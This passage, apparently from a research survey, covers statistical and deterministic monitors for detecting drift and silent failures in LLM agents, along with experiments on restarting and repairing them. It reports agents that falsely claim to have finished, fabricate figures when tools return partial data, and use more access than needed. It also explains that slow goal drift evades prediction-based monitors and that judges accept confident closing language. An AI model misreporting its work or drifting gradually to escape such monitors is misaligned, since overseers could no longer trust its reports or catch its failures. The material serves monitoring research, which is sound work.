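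$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold *h*. At every step it subtracts a small constant κ, called the slack, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. With a slack of 0.5 and values of 0.3, 1.4 and 0.9, a sum that starts at 0 stays at 0, then rises to 0.9 and then 1.3.

If the agent drifts and the average measurement rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 after about 10 steps. A simpler monitor might raise an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations above the healthy average. After the same shift, each step has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding that limit, so the alarm takes about 44 steps on average, longer than the whole invoice run. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the cumulative sum also raises fewer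 false alarms, about one every 940 healthy steps compared with one every 740 for the fixed limit.

A shift smaller than the slack takes long to detect. If the average rises by only 0.25, the sum loses 0.25 per step on average and keeps returning to zero. Random variation eventually pushes it over the threshold, but only after about 140 steps. Lowering the slack to 0.125 still leaves an average delay of about 80 steps, because the threshold then has to rise to about 13 to keep false alarms equally rare. A 40-step run is therefore too short to reveal so small a change reliably.

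These figures assume that designers know how measurements vary in healthy runs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls this assumption impractical for the free-form text that language models receive and produce. In practice, designers have to set the threshold from recorded healthy runs.

### A statistical monitor on 2,823 recorded runs

Dubey tested this approach on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models (Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three kinds of agent framework. In most of the relevant datasets, Dubey injected a failure at a known step. The paper states in one passage that 770 of the runs used real tools and in another that all of them did. The smaller number is more likely to be right, because the paper lists mock tools among its limitations.

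The monitor turns each step into telemetry, a fixed list of measurements. The basic version has 43:

- 32 numbers from a hash of the three-character sequences in the step's text, which needs no language model;
- four measures of how uncertain the agent's model was about the words it produced;
- the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

The echo-state network described earlier predicts the next step's measurements. Dubey divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs and feeds the result into a cumulative sum. The text, uncertainty and action measurements each have their own sum, and the alarm depends on whichever is highest. A single average over all 43 measurements would dilute a change that affected only the four uncertainty measures.

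The threshold was meant to allow alarms in 5% of healthy runs. Detection then varied widely with the type of failure:

| Injected failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| Loop | 48% to 100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt goal change | 66% to 86% in four of the five datasets that included it |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
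| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

The monitor therefore detects most abrupt goal changes, but no monitor of this type that Dubey tried detected slow goal drift. The network predicts each step from the ones before it, so if the agent moves away from the task gradually, every step is close to the prediction. The prediction errors and their cumulative sum then stay small. Only a measure of whether the run remained consistent with itself responded to the drift, and only weakly.

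The figures for corrupted input are low for a different reason, which is that a wrong document changes what the agent knows but may not change how it behaves. Dubey added nine measurements of the tool results themselves, such as whether they contained valid data and were relevant to the query. These raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% of 313 runs, and detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79% of 561. They made no difference in frameworks where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

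### Steps remaining after the onset

A cumulative sum takes time to grow, so Dubey also compared the echo-state monitor with one that takes less computation and scores each step separately. The second monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of measurements is, given how they normally vary together. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps remained after the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps left, and 9 points higher with three or fewer. In two datasets of short research tasks, the Mahalanobis monitor ranked failing runs better, with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.665 against 0.777 and 0.556.

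Across the 1,002 runs in this comparison, the echo-state monitor caught 645 failures and the cheaper one caught 429. Neither caught the remaining 300. One of Dubey's charts of this comparison includes a simulator among the deployments, so some of the runs may have been simulated.

Run length also explains most of the gap between the monitor's detection rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash (38% of failures) and on a matching set of Qwen runs (57%). Half of the Gemini failures left no more than four steps after the onset, while the median for Qwen was eight. Among failures with a similar number of steps left, the rates were almost equal, at 53% and 56%. Removing the uncertainty measures didn't change the AUROC on any of four datasets, so the monitor can work with commercial models that don't provide them.

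The monitor works best on long-running failures, which a limit on turns or money would also end eventually. The benefit to a supervisor is therefore only the work saved by acting on the alarm instead of waiting for that limit.

### Simulated telemetry and natural failures

Dubey tested the monitor in a simulator that generates the measurements directly, without running a language model. The monitor detected 71% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, and raised the alarm 4.6 steps ahead on average. Because Dubey chose how each simulated failure would affect the measurements, the test shows only that the monitor can recover a pattern built into the data. Dubey doesn't base any claims about deployment on this result.

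The simulator is useful for comparing designs because it can start the drift at any point. A trained recurrent network outperformed the echo-state network once Dubey gave it the same separate cumulative sums. How the monitor accumulates evidence therefore mattered more than which network produced it. The echo-state network is still faster to fit, taking 1.7 seconds compared with 68 for the trained network.

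Injected failures may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. Dubey ran 30 tasks without injected failures, at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. Eleven failed: seven stopped silently, three made up a count, and one mixed retrieved material with unsupported claims. The monitors caught one of the three fabrications, and across all eleven failures they performed worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. None of the eleven involved goal drift, so the detection rate for natural drift remains unknown. Dubey uses deterministic checks for omissions and fabrications instead.

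### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. On Llama, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The failures on Llama were evidently detectable, but the monitor had been comparing Llama's behaviour with a baseline from Qwen.

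An operator who changes the model therefore has to collect healthy runs again before the alarms are informative. Fitting the monitor takes seconds, but gathering and checking the runs takes longer, and the agent has no working statistical monitor in the meantime. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that once a change detector signals a real break from the old regime, earlier calibration may no longer be valid. Fresh data doesn't always solve the problem. In the high-temperature runs, the monitor still flagged 36% of healthy runs when its baseline came from the same temperature.

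Dubey also applied the monitor to two collections that other researchers had built. On AFTraj-2K, which has 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs, the ranking held, but the alarm threshold caught hardly any failures. Of the failures, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 53 failures continued for at least nine steps after the onset, and the echo-state monitor detected 51% of those.

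On ATBench, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31% of the unsafe runs. It detected about half of those in which the agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

Dubey describes the AFTraj-2K result as a transfer without adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to chance-level performance between Qwen and Llama. Run length may explain part of the discrepancy. A cumulative sum has more chances to rise in a longer run, so if failed runs tend to be longer, they will rank higher for that reason alone. Cho and colleagues compared their automaton features with run length to rule this out, and the same comparison would help here.

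Thresholds also fail to carry over in other kinds of monitor. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor that measures text similarity on two models, Luna and Sol. A threshold that produced no alarms on 192 legitimate replies during calibration flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's on new legitimate tasks. It also caught only 1 of Luna's 19 failures, while a looser threshold caught 11. Training on labelled failures doesn't solve the problem. In *PrefixGuard*, 25 of the 48 trained versions of the learned monitor raised no alarm on any test run when the target was 10% false alarms.

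### Drift signals in larger coding agents

Dubey's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its agents used small models. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) monitored coding agents that used larger models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax-M2.5), though these are still weaker than the best models of 2026. The agents fixed real software issues from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

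The monitor uses hand-written rules, so it doesn't need a baseline of healthy runs before it can start. It sorts each step into a phase, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code or testing the fix. It then checks for ten signals of drift, including editing before finding the bug, submitting without a test, repeating a cycle and staying in one phase for more than seven steps. The seven-step limit does come from past runs, where the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. That is a small difference to base an alarm on.

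At least one signal appeared in 86% of unsupervised runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the three models. The agents solved an average of 29% and 50% of the issues, respectively. So even if every failed run contained a signal, more than half of the successful runs must have contained one too, and a supervisor that restarted every flagged run would discard them. Many of these signals occur in ordinary work on a hard problem.

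Liu and colleagues had the supervisor give advice instead. When a rule fires, the agent receives a suggestion for its next step, usually from a stronger language model. The supervisor also blocks the most worrying actions, but at most five times in a row. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% of issues alone, 28.8% with advice every five steps, and 34.1% with advice when the rules fired. For the other two models, the rules beat the fixed schedule by two to three percentage points. This suggests that the signals help identify when it is useful to intervene, even though they are poor evidence that a run will fail.

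### A decline with no healthy beginning

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested cumulative sums and four other alarms on 100-turn dialogues. In each dialogue, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B or Gemma 3 12B kept track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock and answered a question about it at every turn. The models had no tools, so the test covers only part of what an agent does, but as in the invoice task, an early mistake can affect every later total.

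Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. A monitor that takes its baseline from the start of a run needs an early stretch of good behaviour, which these dialogues lacked. If its baseline were the first 30 turns, it would classify failure as normal. Dubey's method avoids this problem by taking its baseline from other, successful runs, but then someone has to check that those runs succeeded.

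The usual warning signs were also misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its reasoning remained about as coherent as before. A model that has settled on a wrong balance can still calculate from it consistently, so an alarm triggered by erratic behaviour will not go off.

Şenol then gave the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn instead of the conversation history. Accuracy over the later turns was now 65% to 71%, and the only changes left were planned increases or decreases in difficulty. A cumulative sum on accuracy, with its threshold set on GPT-4o-mini, flagged 13 of the 18 dialogues with a change and none of the 12 stable ones. With the same threshold on Llama-3 70B, it flagged 14 of the 18 dialogues with a change and 3 of the 12 stable ones.

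This alarm can't be used in service because an operator doesn't normally know whether each answer is right. A sum on the coherence of the reasoning could be used, but it detected only 5, 5 and 8 of 18 changes in the three models. Şenol designed this analysis after seeing earlier results, so it needs a new test.

### Comparing messages with written examples

An agent can drift in how it works rather than in what it works on. For instance, a coding agent may gradually stop following an instruction to test its changes. Wang (2026) calls this persona drift and describes a detector for it in *Nautilus Compass*. The detector compares messages with human-written examples using an embedding model, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Like Dubey's echo-state monitor, the detector is a borderline case of a non-learned monitor.

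The default set has 25 examples of good practice, such as checking that a website works after an update, and 35 of bad practice, such as assuming that it works. The detector finds the three closest examples of each kind and calculates a score by subtracting the average similarity to the bad ones from the average for the good ones. A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, as does a very close match with any single bad example. The alert goes into the agent's context.

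The detector scores the user's message, not the agent's reply or actions. It can warn that a request resembles a past mistake, but it cannot directly detect that the agent has drifted. If the invoice agent stopped checking totals while the user's messages stayed the same, the score would not change.

The reported accuracy also calls for caution. On 100 invented messages, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote abstract principles as concrete actions, and to 0.84 with a better embedding model. It reached 0.92 only after Wang turned ten misclassified test messages into new examples, so the detector had already seen part of the test. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but the body of the paper still lists that result as forthcoming.

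Wang also tested whether the alerts changed how six commercial models responded to 20 risky requests. A seventh model scored the replies for safe conduct. The average was 0.830 without alerts and 0.840 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87, the only clear gain among four measures, but it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

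In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measuring how strongly each message depends on the one before it. When they replaced responses with others from the same conversation, the measured dependence fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure responds to broken connections. They present it as a possible basis for a monitor, but it has no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate yet. Although it needs no labelled failures, an operator would have to compare it with the system's usual level to recognise drift.

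### Change across sessions

The most direct figures on long-term drift come from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). The paper combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means no change. The measures cover answer consistency, tool use, coordination between agents, and signs such as longer outputs or more human corrections. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

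Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures are projections from a model of how agents might behave, not observations. The comparison is also partly circular, because the index counts human interventions and Rath reports that systems with a low index need more interventions. The index might be a reasonable list of things to record, but its threshold has no support from real runs.

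Şenol's analysis offers better grounds for monitoring across sessions. Suppose a monitor averages the success of the last *W* turns in each of *m* sessions. If the success rate falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and the outcomes are independent, the smallest fall it can detect is about

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

where α is the false-alarm rate, β is the detection rate, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *q*. With a starting success rate of 80%, 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, a single session reveals only a fall of about 24 percentage points. Six sessions together reveal a fall of 10 points, and 18 sessions a fall of 5.

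That applies to a single look at the data. A monitor that looks after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. In Şenol's simulations of complete alarms, the smallest detectable fall was about 50 points with one session, 20 points with six sessions, and 10 points with 18. On the real dialogues with correct summaries, a cumulative sum over groups of six detected all three patterns of planned change in both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. It also raised an alarm in one of the four stable groups, but four groups are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

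Pooling suits gradual changes that affect many runs at once, such as those after a model update. The operator needs a way to measure success, such as having a clerk check a sample of invoices each day. A pooled alarm doesn't identify a run to restart, so the operator has to look for something the runs have in common.

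## Experiments on failures that raise no error

Drift changes an agent's behavior in ways a statistical monitor can measure, but a silent failure may change very little. The invoice agent that stops after 37 invoices behaves normally until its last message, in which it reports success. To study such failures, researchers need evidence of the outcome from a source other than the agent, such as the contents of a database after the run.

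### Labels from the final database state

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) introduces SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. In its main part, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, handles flight bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. A run succeeds only if it leaves the database in the state that the correct actions would have produced, whatever the agent told the customer. Of 660 runs, 596 failed.

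They then searched each failed run for a decisive step, after which the agent could no longer complete the task. Their method, called counterfactual replay, needs no human judgement. A program replays the run on a fresh copy of the database, stops after each step in turn, and applies the correct actions from there. If these produce the right final state, the run was still recoverable at that point. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight and the agent cancels the booking. The cancellation is the decisive step if the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state after it.

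Only 66 of the 596 failures had a decisive step (11% overall, 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail). In the other 530, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, often by transferring the customer to a person. The share with a decisive step also depends on the agent. In a similar test on failed runs by the stronger GPT-4.1, taken from a newer version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures had one. SILENT-Bench therefore mostly tests monitors on a weak agent that stops too soon.

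### Step counts, repetition and internal activations

Naagarajan and Streif scored the 660 runs with several monitors:

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708 to 0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652 to 0.777 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | 0.592 to 0.750 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564 to 0.723 |
| Text similarity to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.480 to 0.624 |
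| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.358 to 0.501 |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Let $h_t$ be the list of *d* activations just before the agent acts at step *t*, and let μ and σ be their means and standard deviations in successful runs. The score of the step is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

which is roughly how many standard deviations an activation lies from its usual value. The run's score is its highest step score. This monitor learns nothing from failures, but unlike an ordinary supervisor it needs access to the inside of the model.

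A plain count of steps came second, and its interval overlaps with that of the activations. In the tests that Naagarajan and Streif planned in advance, the activations clearly beat transcript length and text similarity, but these tests did not include the step count, so the advantage over it is less certain. The step count had an AUROC of 0.769 on airline tasks but only 0.585 on retail. Failing airline agents tend to work longer before they give up, so a threshold that suits one kind of task may not suit another.

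Cycle detection looks for repeated tool calls, repeated moves between tools, and messages that resemble earlier ones. Its count of repeated calls and moves found any repetition in only 27% of failed runs, and in 14% of successful ones. An agent that stops early is unlikely to loop, so the repetition rules that OpenHands and OpenRouter use would miss most of these failures.

The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, an open model that read each full transcript. It classified 99% of the runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict. The ranking separated failures from successes no better than chance. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same transfer to a person as a failed one, and the transcript then doesn't show which outcome was correct.

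Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether judges could tell real successes on τ²-bench from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Advani tried five judges and five prompts, and no combination scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained on labelled failures, scored 0.83 on new tasks, but fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse.

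In many of the SILENT-Bench failures, a tool returned an error during the run, so they aren't completely silent. To isolate the hardest cases, Naagarajan and Streif dropped every run with a tool error and pooled runs from two versions of the collection, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. A monitor using the model's activations ranked these runs only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC fell to 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Text similarity scored 0.582, and its interval included chance.

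Naagarajan and Streif also calculated what share of alarms would be correct if failures were rarer. They used a monitor that combines activations, text similarity and tool errors, and that flags 10% of healthy runs. A quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

### Why naming the last step looks accurate

To roll a run back, a supervisor must first identify where the run went wrong. Researchers test monitors on this by comparing the step each monitor picks with a labelled step. On three parts of SILENT-Bench, always picking the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested on those parts did better.

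The rule succeeds because of how the runs were labeled. A run in which the agent gave up has no decisive step, so the label marks the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On the 38 runs where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the best rule based on position was correct 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. Guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps. A judge's accuracy also depended on the labeling convention, rising from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs when the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step.

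A score on such labels therefore measures agreement with a convention more than skill at diagnosing failures. The absence of a decisive step mostly makes a supervisor's job easier. If the task was still achievable when the agent gave up, there is nothing to roll back and the agent can continue from where it stopped, so the supervisor only has to detect that the work is unfinished.

### Four checks on the invoice task

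A statistical monitor has to infer unfinished work from indirect signs, while a deterministic check can test for it directly. Dubey wrote four checks that carry over to the invoice task:

- The total check recomputes the stated total from the tool results.
- The coverage check looks for every required call, here 40 reads and one write.
- The shape check tests whether each result has a form that the tool can produce. An invoice might need a supplier, a date and an amount.
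- The completion check tests whether the run ended with an empty message or a bare tool call instead of an answer.

None of them needs to know that the correct total is 48,210 euros. Applied to six faulty runs, they give these results:

| Fault | Total | Coverage | Shape | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads everything but records 48,120 euros | Alarm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Invoice 31 returns nothing and agent enters 1,180 euros | Alarm | Pass | Alarm | Pass |
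| Invoice 12 returns an error page and agent leaves it out | Pass | Pass | Alarm | Pass |
| Agent stops after 37 invoices and claims to have finished | Pass | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Run ends with an empty message after 20 invoices | No total to test | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |
| Scan of invoice 23 gives 9,100 euros instead of 910 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The total check passes the agent that stopped after 37 invoices, because its total matches the 37 amounts it received. The shape check can flag a bad result as soon as it arrives, whereas the total check can run only after the agent answers.

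### How many failures the checks caught

In Dubey's main comparison, the total check caught 60% of failures, and adding the coverage check raised this to 96%. Neither check flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor flagged 11 of them and caught slightly fewer failures than the total check alone.

Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from this set, so the result partly reflects prior knowledge of those failures. A fairer test applied the unchanged checks to 120 later runs on new tasks. The total check caught 54% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Together they caught all 36 runs with arithmetic errors but only 4 of the 8 with hallucinated figures. The small drop from the first set's result suggests that the checks were not simply tailored to that set, though the new tasks had the same form.

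The checks also worked without adjustment on Llama 3.1 8B, where they caught all 110 failures. Unlike the statistical monitor, a check on arithmetic doesn't depend on how a particular model usually behaves. The checks raised no false alarms on Llama, but only 10 of its runs were healthy, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

The shape check has been tested on more runs. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted tool results. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault. The completion check caught all seven silent stops in Dubey's 30 high-temperature runs, with no false alarms.

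Dubey also tested a grounding check, which requires every amount of money the agent states to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of results. It caught only about half of 11 provoked cases in which the agent invented an input. The check needs a tight limit on combinations, because if it accepted any subtotal of a list of invoices, it would accept almost any invented figure. Forty invoices have about a trillion possible subtotals, but there are fewer than five million whole-cent amounts up to 48,210 euros.

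### Wrong data that looks right

The misread invoice passes all four checks because the agent correctly processed a wrong number. As shown earlier, no monitor can distinguish such a run from a healthy one if their traces are identical. But bad data often leaves a clue, which the agent might notice without help.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested how often agents report faulty tool results. The software records a run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool result changed and the other recorded results held fixed. It has ten scenarios for each of 12 faults, and four of the faults are deliberate attacks. An agent passes a scenario if it reports the problem instead of treating the result as sound. The five agents, which used four different models, each passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios.

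They did well when a tool visibly failed. On average, they passed 8.6 of 10 scenarios with a timeout and 9.4 of 10 with a server error. Bad data without an error was much harder:

| Fault in the data | Average passed, of 10 | Check that might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date value | 5.0 | Compare its date with the oldest date allowed |
| Two tools give conflicting values | 5.2 | Compare the values |
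| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | Test whether the result is relevant to the query |
| Empty result | 4.2 | Require at least one record |

The best agent passed 29 of these 40 scenarios and the weakest passed 13. In one scenario, the task was to find India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents reported that figure as current. The result included the year, so a hand-written rule about dates could have caught the error, though a rule that tests relevance is harder to write.

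Mazumder and Lia also gave the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, an automatic retry. It then passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, because the fault affected only one call and the second attempt reached a working tool. With out-of-date data, it passed three or four scenarios whatever protection they added, since no error occurred to trigger a retry. Smaller changes in their results mean little, because the same agent without any protection passed eight server-error scenarios in one set of results and five in another. They wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe the findings as a hypothesis.

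*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports similar results from a larger experiment. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and the experiment injected nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults. When a tool denied permission, agents admitted failure in 78% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stated such an answer in 38% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

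The agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data. In 91% of runs where a call returned such data, they repeated the call at most once, so a rule that counts repeated calls would have had very few to count. Among runs with lasting faults, only 7% ended in fabrication when the agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 21% when it retried once or not at all. A supervisor that looks for repeated errors would therefore mainly flag runs that usually end in an honest report of failure.

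Kaynar and colleagues then added code that tested final answers much like Dubey's total and grounding checks, and let the agent revise a rejected answer once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.4% of all faulty runs. Some of this drop may not be due to the code, because a language model apparently still advised the agent after errors. The rate didn't fall on partial data (38.3% before and 40.7% after), where recomputing a total from half the rows gives the same wrong total.

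A coverage check can fail in the same way. If the tool that lists the invoices returns only 20 of the 40, and the supervisor takes its list from that tool, an agent that reads those 20 will pass. The supervisor must get the total from another source, such as the clerk who sent the batch.

### How much of the task someone has to specify

These checks work only where someone has already specified part of the task. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks were more varied than Dubey's, and their code was less reliable. When a task asked for a figure derived from a total, such as a converted amount, the code sometimes compared the answer with the wrong quantity and rejected correct answers. Dubey's result of no false alarms may therefore not hold for a supervisor that handles many kinds of task.

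But a partial specification can be enough. The total check needs only a rule that correct answers obey, and the same rule works for every batch of invoices. Company policies can supply such rules too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that read an airline's database before each change and block the change if it breaks the airline's policy. They raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. More than half of the runs still failed, because an agent can obey the policy without doing what the customer asked.

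A check can be useful even when it doesn't help the agent finish. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues this for checks that run before an action takes effect, because refusing the action turns a silent error into a visible one that the agent can respond to. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) measured a similar effect in agents that do computer-aided design. The agents claimed to have finished on 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When the agents had to measure their work before making a claim, silent failures fell to 5, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%. The agents also claimed success less often, on about 81% of attempts.

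A supervisor can measure the dimensions of a design or check the total of a batch of invoices. For a task like "improve this codebase", it could check that the tests still pass and that the agent changed no files outside the project, but the code could meet both conditions and be no better than before.

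## Experiments on restarting and repairing agents

After detecting a failure, a supervisor can have the agent try again. The new attempt's chance of success depends largely on why the earlier one failed.

### When another attempt can succeed

Suppose a share *q* of failures are deterministic, so no repeat will ever succeed, and each new attempt at the others succeeds with probability *s*. If the attempts are independent, the share of failures that *k* restarts recover is

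$$R_k = (1-q)\left(1-(1-s)^k\right).$$

If 40% of failures are deterministic and each restart has a 50% chance of fixing any of the others, one restart recovers 30% of the failures. A second restart adds 15 percentage points and a third adds 7.5, for a total of 52.5%. Further restarts cannot raise the total above 60%.

The success rate falls from 30% on the first restart to 21% on the second and 14% on the third, because deterministic failures make up a growing share of the remaining runs. A designer who measured only the first restart and assumed that later ones would do equally well would expect three restarts to recover 66% of failed runs.

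A restart also adds little if the agent can already recover by itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested an automatic retry rule on 102 coding tasks. The rule repeated a failed call at most twice, waiting one second before the first retry and two before the second. When the sandbox failed for two calls and then worked again, the agent recovered in all 102 runs without the rule. When the agent lost its environment late in a task, the rule fired in 101 runs, but no later operation in the environment succeeded. The retries made no significant difference to task success under any of the faults.

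Some tasks are too hard for the agent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports 20 new attempts, with a budget of 60 calls each, at coding tasks that agents had failed in five attempts of 30 calls each. One new attempt succeeded, within its first 30 calls.

### The cost of restarting healthy runs

A false alarm makes the supervisor restart a run that would have succeeded. The new run usually succeeds too, but it might not, and it costs time and money. Let *P* be the precision of the alarms, *r* the chance that a restart rescues a failing run, and ℓ the chance that a healthy run fails after a restart. Let *c* be the net cost of a restart, as a fraction of the value of a completed task. The average gain per alarm is

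$$P\,r-(1-P)\,\ell-c,$$

so restarting is worthwhile only if

$$P>\frac{\ell+c}{r+\ell}.$$

The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised 30 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, a precision of 39%. If *r* is 30% and ℓ is 5%, restarting every flagged run rescues nine failing runs and loses about two healthy ones. If restarts were free, they would be worthwhile at any precision above 14%. But if each restart costs a tenth of the value of a completed task, the precision has to exceed 43%, so restarting the runs this monitor flags is not worthwhile. When a deterministic check raises no false alarms, *P* is 1, and a restart is worthwhile if *r* exceeds *c*.

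The values of *r* and ℓ are hard to measure. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* used recorded attempts, with no live restarts, to estimate whether an agent should restart or continue at call 16 of a 30-call budget. Across 13 combinations of task and model, some estimates favoured restarting and others continuing, but every confidence interval included zero. The analysis shows that knowing a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates isn't enough to decide whether to restart a run.

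### Naming the failed check

Dubey tested live repairs on 55 failing runs that the deterministic checks had flagged. The supervisor rolled each run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. The agent kept its earlier tool results and repeated only the work that followed. For each run, every repair method started from the same point, and a separate program graded the answers. The recovery rates below are averages over three repeats.

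| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered | *p*-value against a fresh sample | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fresh sample) | 16% | | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.0347 | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, with its values | 36% | 0.0192 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
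| An adaptive choice of repair | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

The fresh sample is the control. It shows that luck accounts for 16 of the 45 percentage points that the best method recovered.

With five comparisons, one is fairly likely to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, so each *p*-value has to be below 0.01. Only the result for naming the failed check meets this threshold. The results for the general instruction and the values are suggestive.

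Surprisingly, giving the values recovered no more runs than the general instruction, even though the message contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. Dubey compared each method only with the fresh sample, so the experiment doesn't establish that leaving out the values is better. But it does suggest that agents can benefit from a prompt to redo the work even if the supervisor doesn't know the answer.

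Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 runs and broke none, because the checks had flagged no correct run. It required about one extra model call per run. A supervisor that acted on the statistical monitor's alarms would also have rolled back some healthy runs, so it might not have achieved the same net gain.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar experience with tool errors. The developers first sent the agent a general "try again" message after every error. Recovery improved substantially when they sorted errors into six types and wrote advice for each, such as telling the agent to reread a file that had changed. They also had to cap the reminders, because an agent that received one at every step could get stuck in a loop over the reminder. The system now stops after three failed recovery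 attempts on the same error.

### Repair by class of failure

The 55 failures above were mostly wrong or incomplete answers. In another experiment, Dubey used the statistical monitor to trigger repairs in 25 live runs, five for each of five types of injected failure. Retrying fixed goal drift in four of five runs but did not fix any other type of failure.

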